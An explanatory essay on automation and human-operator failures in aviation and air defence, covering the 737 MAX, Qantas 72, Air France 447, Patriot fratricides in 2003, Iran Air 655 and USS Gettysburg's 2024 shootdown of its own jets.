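Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The company restored the "AOA DISAGREE" message and added MCAS to the manuals and training.

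Comparing two sensors can show that something is wrong but not which sensor is right, so the new MCAS does nothing if they disagree. This is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, which matters only in unusual manoeuvres. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because of ice, the single activation and the limit on its force provide further protection. Even then, pilots no longer have to diagnose the fault to keep control.

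### Qantas 72 and three data units

A system that has to keep working after a sensor fails needs at least three sensors, so that it can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. The Airbus A330 has three air data units, but this did not protect Qantas Flight 72. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down, throwing people against the ceiling. It pitched down again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 119 injured among the 315 people on board.

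The bureau's final report, published in 2011, traced the fault to one data unit that had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, including some for the angle of attack. The flight control computers compared the values from all three units. If one suddenly differed from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live data. This handled nearly every kind of spike. But when a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it and lowered the nose to correct a dangerously high angle of attack that did not exist.

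The other two units were sending correct data throughout. Redundancy failed because the software that compared the units had a very narrow gap in its logic, and adding more units would not necessarily have closed it. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Airbus later rewrote the software.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once. The aircraft did not respond at first, but within about two seconds it did, and he levelled off. He then flew by hand to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely. Qantas 72 had far more height to spare than either MAX, and its false commands were brief. The captain's instinctive reaction was also the right one, and he could stop each dive without knowing its cause. The MAX crews had to work out that a system they knew little or nothing about was moving the stabiliser,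 and then disconnect it before the controls became too heavy.

Boeing's hazard analysis depended on pilots responding correctly to a fault, but the company had not tested that response under realistic conditions. In a realistic test, unsuspecting pilots would have faced a false sensor reading just after take-off, with the stick shaker running, the displays disagreeing and a controller calling. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alert a failure can set off whenever they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had called for similar improvements in 2002, long before Boeing designed the MAX.

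## Air France 447 and the sudden return of control

Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its speed probes and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled back on the stick and stalled an aircraft that could have flown on almost undisturbed. Less than eight months earlier, the captain of Qantas 72, also an A330, had instinctively pulled back too, but there it was the right response to a false reading. Flight 447 hit the Atlantic 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers needed almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The main account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that later took part in the Ethiopian inquiry.

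### From iced probes to a stall

The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air. If ice crystals enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them, the measured pressure drops and so does the displayed speed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. On Flight 447, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and was wrong for 29 seconds.

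The autopilot needs consistent airspeed readings, so it disconnected. The flight control computers also changed the control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The aircraft was now in alternate law, which replaces that limit with a stall warning. It also responded differently in roll.

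The captain had left for a routine rest about eight minutes earlier. The junior copilot, aged 32, was flying from the right-hand seat. The copilot on the left had more than twice his flying hours, but the captain had implicitly put the junior copilot in charge.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | At 35,000 feet, the aircraft rolls right; the junior copilot takes over and raises the nose |
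| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The senior copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed is correct again, at 223 knots; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the junior copilot applies full thrust and raises the nose further |
| About 1 minute | The speed displays agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
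| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The junior copilot lowers the nose, and the warning returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude barely changed.

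At that height there was little room for error. The angle of attack in cruise was only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning. Each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, so the margin was roughly 40 knots, and a climb uses up speed quickly. If an aircraft moving through the air at 460 knots coasts 3,000 feet upwards, with its thrust just balancing drag, it slows to about 380. (These are true airspeeds, which at this height are much higher than the displayed ones.)

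The first pull on the stick is fairly easy to explain. The disconnection startled the pilot, the aircraft had just moved in turbulence, and Air France had not trained its crews to fly by hand at high altitude. The iced probe had also made his altimeter show a false loss of about 330 feet, because the computers use speed to correct the altitude reading. He may have been trying to climb back. BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept the nose up. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before the disconnection.

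### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The crew received many alerts, but none identified the underlying problem. The computers had changed the control law because they detected a pattern typical of several iced probes, yet no message on the central warning screen mentioned unreliable speeds. The screen listed lost functions one after another, along with a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA thought this could make a crew worry about flying too fast, and raising the nose is a natural response to that worry. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

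The iced probes also interfered with the stall warning. Its angle-of-attack threshold depends on speed, and in the first few seconds the false low speeds raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, so the warning cut out when it should have continued. It sounded in bursts of less than a second, and the senior copilot asked, "What is that?"

Later, the stalled aircraft was falling with its nose up, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings because the vanes need enough airflow to be reliable. This rule prevents false stall warnings, but on Flight 447 it silenced a true one at an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot lowered the nose about half a minute later, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it would have seemed to cause the alarm to a crew with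 no other explanation.

This reversal cannot explain the stall, because the crew had already heard the warning for 54 seconds without mentioning it. The speed displays were correct for most of that time. The reversal may have prevented a late recovery, but recovery was already unlikely by then. BEA judged that from about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

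The stall warning probably misled the captain most. He walked in as it was stopping and had not seen the climb, and the senior copilot told him only that they had "tried everything". His arrival was in effect a second handover, with even less information than the first.

Other crews distrusted the warning as well. In earlier incidents of the same kind, almost all the pilots who heard it found it surprising and irrelevant.

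### The flight director and the sidesticks

The flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer the aircraft. The bars disappeared when the speeds became inconsistent. The procedure for unreliable speed calls for switching the flight director off, but nobody did, so the bars reappeared whenever two speed sources agreed. From 42 seconds after the disconnection, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and they kept doing so through nearly all of the 54-second stall warning.

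The BEA thought the flight director bars probably influenced the junior copilot and gave him a reason to doubt the stall warning. The recorders can't show where he was looking, but he kept the nose close to the pitch the bars indicated, on average slightly above it. The bars are a weaker explanation for the start of the climb, because they were missing for much of the first 20 seconds. When they reappeared with a climb rate as their target, they at first indicated that he should lower the nose.

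The sidesticks received much less weight. The A330's sticks are not linked, so when one pilot pulls back, the other stick does not move. BEA remarked that a pilot cannot easily see a colleague's inputs, and that darkness and cloud make the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor. Still, the senior copilot noticed the climb on his instruments and told his colleague several times to descend, within about half a minute of the disconnection. He apparently did not realise how little the junior copilot then lowered the nose. Linked sticks would probably have helped him feel it. They might also have prevented some confusion about who was flying when, a minute later, the senior copilot took control and the junior copilot took it back almost at once without saying so.

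### Bainbridge's argument and pilots' skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they could not solve, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators' skills fade from lack of practice, and they have to take over without the understanding of the situation they would have gained by doing the work up to that point. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training because people so seldom have to step in.

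The junior copilot's record fits this description. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot does most of the flying between takeoff and landing. He had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator four months earlier, but at low altitude and without the series of messages that the crew of Flight 447 faced.

BEA studied 13 other incidents in which A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time. Four crews failed to identify the problem as unreliable speed, and there was no sign that any crew had followed the procedure for it. Yet all 13 crews kept control, and apart from deliberate descents they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The sample is not random, because BEA could use only incidents with enough data. Still, it suggests that pilots used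 to automation can usually hold an aircraft steady by hand but have more trouble working out what has failed.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports the same division in an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments mostly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The pilots knew it was a test, so the results are weak evidence of how they would fly when startled. The experiment does suggest that Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to diagnosis than to handling.

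Airliners have also become much safer as they have become more automated. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates the risk of death at one per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. Engines, weather radar, collision warnings and training all improved over the same decades, so automation explains only part of the improvement. But the trend makes it hard to believe that fading skills have caused more deaths than automation has prevented. Bainbridge's argument can still hold, because the total number of accidents can fall while a larger share of the remaining accidents begin with a handover.

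### Hard limits and overridable ones

Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's limits that the pilot can override fail in different ways. On Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. The two pilots' control columns also move together.

A hard limit protects an aircraft from its pilot's mistakes. If Flight 447 had stayed in normal law with correct data, the same inputs would not have stalled it. But the limit depends on sensors, and it was lost along with the speed readings, just before the pilot made the mistake it was designed to prevent. The BEA thought he might still have believed the aircraft could not stall. On Qantas 72, by contrast, the protection itself responded to false readings.

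Giving the pilot the final say protects against faulty sensors, provided that the pilot understands what is happening. The 737 MAX crews did not have that protection with MCAS. In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 with a blocked pitot tube stalled and crashed off the Dominican Republic, killing all 189 people on board, even though its columns were linked and no computer limited what its pilots could do. Neither philosophy is safer in general, because a designer can't know in advance whether the sensors or the pilot will be wrong in an emergency.

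### Changes after the crash

The crash led to new rules for speed sensors and changes in pilot training (Associated Press, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty*, 2026). Within months, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of sensor fitted to Flight 447 and to use another manufacturer's sensors for at least two of the three on each aircraft.

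In 2010 Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers agreed on a stall procedure that begins with lowering the nose. Earlier training had emphasised full thrust and losing as little height as possible, which suits a stall warning near the ground. The junior copilot may have been following that training when he applied full thrust and raised the nose to about 12 degrees. BEA pointed out that the stall-warning procedure for take-off used 12.5 degrees. Since 2019, American airline pilots have also had to practise full stalls in simulators, under a rule prompted at least as much by a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 as by Air France 447.

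### The criminal case

Investigating judges dropped the French criminal case in 2019, but an appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial in 2021. A lower court acquitted both in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes caused the crash. Prosecutors appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to the court's summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

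*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) sets out the court's reasons. Airbus should have provided a message explaining the failure within seconds, introduced a stall recovery procedure and warned airlines properly about the probes. It had also kept the failure classed as "major" instead of "hazardous", and the court found the higher class would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft. Boeing later classed MCAS failures as "major" too. The court also found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

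The court rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. That is hard to reconcile with the sequence in BEA's report, which includes the pilot's inappropriate inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. But BEA does not assign blame, and the court had to decide whether the companies' negligence had contributed to the deaths. The 13 crews who kept control show that pilots could manage the failure without better training or a clearer message, but not that Airbus and Air France were entitled to rely on pilots doing so.

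Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. The court will review whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly, but it will not re-examine the facts of the crash. According to Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial.

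## Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

The crew of Air France 447 heard a correct stall warning for 54 seconds and never mentioned it. Air-defence crews have also failed to act on correct information from their systems, and they have acted on false alarms. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets after the batteries' computers wrongly reported enemy missiles. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was diving towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing.

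### What each system leaves to its crew

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's air battle from a cabin on a truck, each with a radar screen. The computer classifies tracks as friendly or hostile. It also distinguishes types of missile and estimates where each will land (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, says in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the soldiers can press a tab to see the measurements behind a symbol, including speed. A battalion command centre oversees several batteries and can order them to fire.

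When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the crew stops it. Hawley had found the firing rules too "brittle", meaning they couldn't reliably handle ambiguous tracks. But the Army later assigned Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to approve each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, units switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had destroyed 41 of 42 Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation later put the figure at no more than four of 47, so the Army's confidence rested partly on an inflated record.

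Aegis does a similar job for a ship. It classifies tracks, matches weapons to targets and can run the whole sequence from tracking to firing. Its automation is easier to adjust than Patriot's, because a captain can decide in advance which kinds of track the ship may fire at without further approval. On the Vincennes, Aegis supplied the information and the captain decided to fire.

### The Tornado taken for an anti-radiation missile

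On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery.

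The computer had followed its classification rules, but the rules were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles used worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the descending jet matched the rules.

The last safeguard, IFF, failed in both the aircraft and the battery. Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery queried the Tornado on Mode 4 and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, though a transponder without power would not have answered that query either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their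 battalion only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

The Ministry of Defence doesn't state which mode the battery was in. It says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone authorised the shot, but Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were generally using automatic mode at the time.

The RAF inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but this runs from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. That figure is harder to reconcile with the others, and it appears in a sentence about ballistic missiles, but the Tornado was not mistaken for one. The RAF's estimate has the best support because its inquiry had the aircraft's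 data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, far longer than Uber's operator had in Tempe. Investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to engage early, and if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, it would have been heading for them.

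US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification rules, the crew's training and the routes planners had given returning aircraft. The RAF's explanation is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, so a system that treats a missing transponder reply as a sign of hostility needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

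Tighter permission to fire would not have been enough. In 1991, Patriot units were on "weapons hold", which allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, and they did not fire on any allied aircraft, according to UPI (2003). Riggs found that in 2003 they were on the much looser "weapons free". But the crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were firing in self-defence, which even weapons hold permits.

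### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. IFF could not have prevented the mistake, because it identifies aircraft, not ground radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, describes the incident in one sentence, leaving it unclear which mode the battery was in and how long the pilot had to decide. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

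After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April this arrangement failed, and a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier from central Iraq.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery reported a missile, and the battalion command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected the track and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

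Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs's unnamed sources support this version and add that the missiles left before anyone could check the target's speed. If Hawley is right, the command centre, which was meant to provide a second check, accidentally caused the launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight, which Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

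The missile track was probably false. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars followed the same aircraft from nearby positions, their pulses could produce false ballistic tracks. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which carries its own radar, flew towards a missile that didn't exist and found White's jet instead. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not explain in its summary how they could confuse it with something so much faster. The battalion's data recorders were broken, according to Riggs, so the question may never be settled.

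Neither the Post nor Riggs reports whether White's jet answered an IFF query. The crews near Karbala had only seconds to decide. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen switched from showing the second jet in White's pair as a jet to showing it as a missile. Riggs's sources said the officers there had more time and held their fire to examine the flight data, despite orders to launch.

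### Why most alarms would be false

When real threats are rare enough, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio it rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(missile | alarm) = (missiles × detection rate) ÷ (missiles × detection rate + friendly flights × false-alarm rate)

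Suppose Patriot recognises every real missile but mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It then gives 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is a real missile is 9 ÷ 50, or 18 per cent. The table shows how this probability changes with the error rate. The error rates are illustrative.

| Friendly flights mislabelled as missiles | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
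|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | About 4 | 69% |

Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported six more Iraqi missiles that Patriot units let pass because of where they would land. Including them raises the figure in the second row only to 27 per cent. Counting flights also makes the task look easier than it was, because about 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The Board thought there could have been millions of such observations. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false alarms.

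Nine of the 11 US engagements were against real missiles, but Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks. If there were 200, only about 4 per cent of the missile tracks on the screens were real. Some of the false tracks may have vanished by themselves, but the crews must have rejected many before deciding what to engage.

A second battery's report is strong evidence only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two batteries each mislabel one flight in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. They will both mislabel only one flight in a million, and more than 99 per cent of alarms raised by both will be real. If the same interference misleads both, the second report adds nothing, and the probability that the alarm is real stays at 18 per cent. On 2 April the operators treated the reports as independent, although their radars were probably interfering with each other.

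An alarm that is probably false may still justify firing, because failing to stop a real missile can do much more harm. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Before the 2003 invasion, intelligence officers had predicted chemical attacks near Karbala, where White died. With no way to learn more, a crew might reasonably fire on an 18 per cent chance of such an attack. But the crew could have learned much more by checking the target's speed, so leaving the launchers on standby for those few seconds would have been very valuable.

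Patriot's procedures were better suited to a war with more enemy missiles per friendly flight. If an enemy fired 100 missiles while 1,000 friendly flights were in the air, the same error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100 true alarms and one false one, and the crew would be right to trust the computer.

### Hawley's account of training by rote

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory took on the question, and he traced the crews' lack of vigilance to how the Army had prepared them.

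The Army taught crews to fight the air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a routine to carry out quickly and correctly. Its own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for leaving out judgement. The Army considered crews who passed them ready for combat, and the crews learned to trust the system without question. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. After 1991 it had also shortened training and used less experienced crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

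The shootdowns therefore look like automation bias, but the operators relied on the computer because the Army had taught them to, not because they were careless. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his explanation is more than hindsight. He concedes, however, that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. This argument is persuasive for the seconds before White's death but less so for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had a minute to decide. According to Riggs's sources, the next day the battery that had shot White down saw 15 missiles on its screens at once. It had authority to fire because it had lost contact with the command centre, but its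 officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If that account is accurate, the crew could disregard the computer once they had a reason to doubt it.

The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, first responded to White's death by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since crews often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

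The Army then revised the software and tried out a larger command post, modelled on an Aegis cruiser's, to give commanders a fuller picture. Hawley's team observed the test in 2006 and found that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017, training had improved to include incidents like the ones in Iraq, and instructors taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other posts before they became proficient. When tests departed from the script, crews still made the old mistakes. Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

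Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, addresses some of Mode 4's weaknesses. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), a weapon can send a final query before firing that gets a reply even from a transponder on standby. This helps when someone has left the transponder on the wrong setting, but it would not have saved the Tornado if its transponder had lost power.

### Iran Air 655

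On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an approaching Iran Air passenger jet for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the jet. By Ding's account, the crew had about four minutes between when the jet appeared on radar and the decision to fire.

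The Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing away from its departure airport, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The report also found that the airliner was transmitting a civilian IFF code. A crewman had reported a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport.

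The investigation's findings don't support the claim, sometimes made, that Aegis itself identified the aircraft as civilian. The altitude and transponder code were consistent with an airliner, but a fighter can climb too, and the crew had to work out from the data what kind of aircraft it was. The accuracy of Aegis in 1988 also doesn't show that it has been reliable on every ship since. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists IFF and data-link faults on that cruiser in 2024.

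### Crew error or poor design

The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They thought the crew had expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. One of the officers responsible for the ship's weapons was also uncomfortable with computers and stuck paper notes on his screen, according to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites.

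Ding accepts that the crew made mistakes but argues that the design of Aegis made them likely. Its display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator in the middle of a fight had to remember or write down an earlier reading and compare it with the new one. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

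Another explanation for the false report of a descent also involves the display. An operator may have mistaken range for altitude. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so the aircraft would have seemed to be diving.

Alternatively, the track numbers may have changed. The Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby American ship, the Sides, had entered it as 4131. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting the crew, then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Someone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would then have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Ding treats this explanation as possible but not established.

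He traces these problems to the waterfall model, in which a contractor settles the requirements first and users test the product only near the end. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, also criticised the tests at sea, because crews could roughly predict the timing and direction of simulated attacks. The agency had finished its interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced them. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

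The evidence about the display is stronger than the evidence about the waterfall model. Jaffe's objection shows that at least one designer foresaw the problem, though he described the argument long afterwards. It's harder to show that a different way of buying software would have prevented the accident. Waterfall development was standard for American military software, so its use in the Vincennes and Patriot systems doesn't establish that it caused the accidents. Ding's one contrasting case is the flight-planning software that the Air Force used in the 2021 Kabul evacuation. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed faults within hours, but the software had a very different task, which didn't involve identifying enemy aircraft.

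Stress and poor design are compatible explanations in any case. People under stress are bad at mental arithmetic, and the Aegis display required some.

The Patriot crews trusted false tracks, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct data. Telling operators to trust the computer less might have saved the pilots in 2003 but would have done harm on the Vincennes, and telling them to trust it more would have had the opposite effects. Putting the target's speed on Patriot's main display and a climb indicator on the Aegis one would probably have helped in both cases. Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot and Aegis crews and concluded that an organisation can reduce automation bias but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. A crew that doesn't defer to the computer has to form its own picture of events, which can be wrong when, as on the Vincennes, there are only four minutes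 to form it.

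## USS Gettysburg's attack on its own jets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighter jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second F/A-18F. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen.

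The Gettysburg is in the same class as the Vincennes and also carries Aegis, but its system had decades of upgrades. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* points out that the Gettysburg had far better sensors and could combine data from many sources. The Vincennes crew misreported what a correct display showed in 1988, while the Gettysburg's display in 2024 lacked the information that would have identified the jets.

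### The hours before the shots

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had also cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser rejoined the carrier three days before the shootdown.

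Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, based on the Navy's 152-page command investigation. Its times are in UTC, three hours behind Yemen. At about 5 p.m. on 21 December, the strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the attack, and members of its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. A US official told TWZ that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who raised it with his superiors. After that, anyone relying on the original plan would have had an outdated idea of which jets were in the air.

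As the jets came back, observers on the Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, anything still flying towards the carrier would probably have been hostile. The jet the cruiser destroyed had been refuelling other aircraft, including the one the second missile narrowly missed.

### Degraded sensors and identity data

The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". Four systems could have marked them as friendly, or at least given the crew reason to doubt they were missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes faults or gaps in all four. The last column of the table is based on what each system does.

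| System | What went wrong | Cue that the crew lost |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent failures: old data stayed on the screen, replies in the newer Mode 5 code did not appear, and replies did not match up with data shared between ships | A coded reply that a missile could not give |
| Link 16, a radio network on which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity | Weeks of poor performance, an outage from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., and a fault affecting the position reports | An identification that didn't depend on radar or IFF |
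| SPY-1, the cruiser's main air-search radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots | Some of each track's history, which could show where the object had come from |
| E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead | A radar malfunction | A second view of the same objects from a different position |

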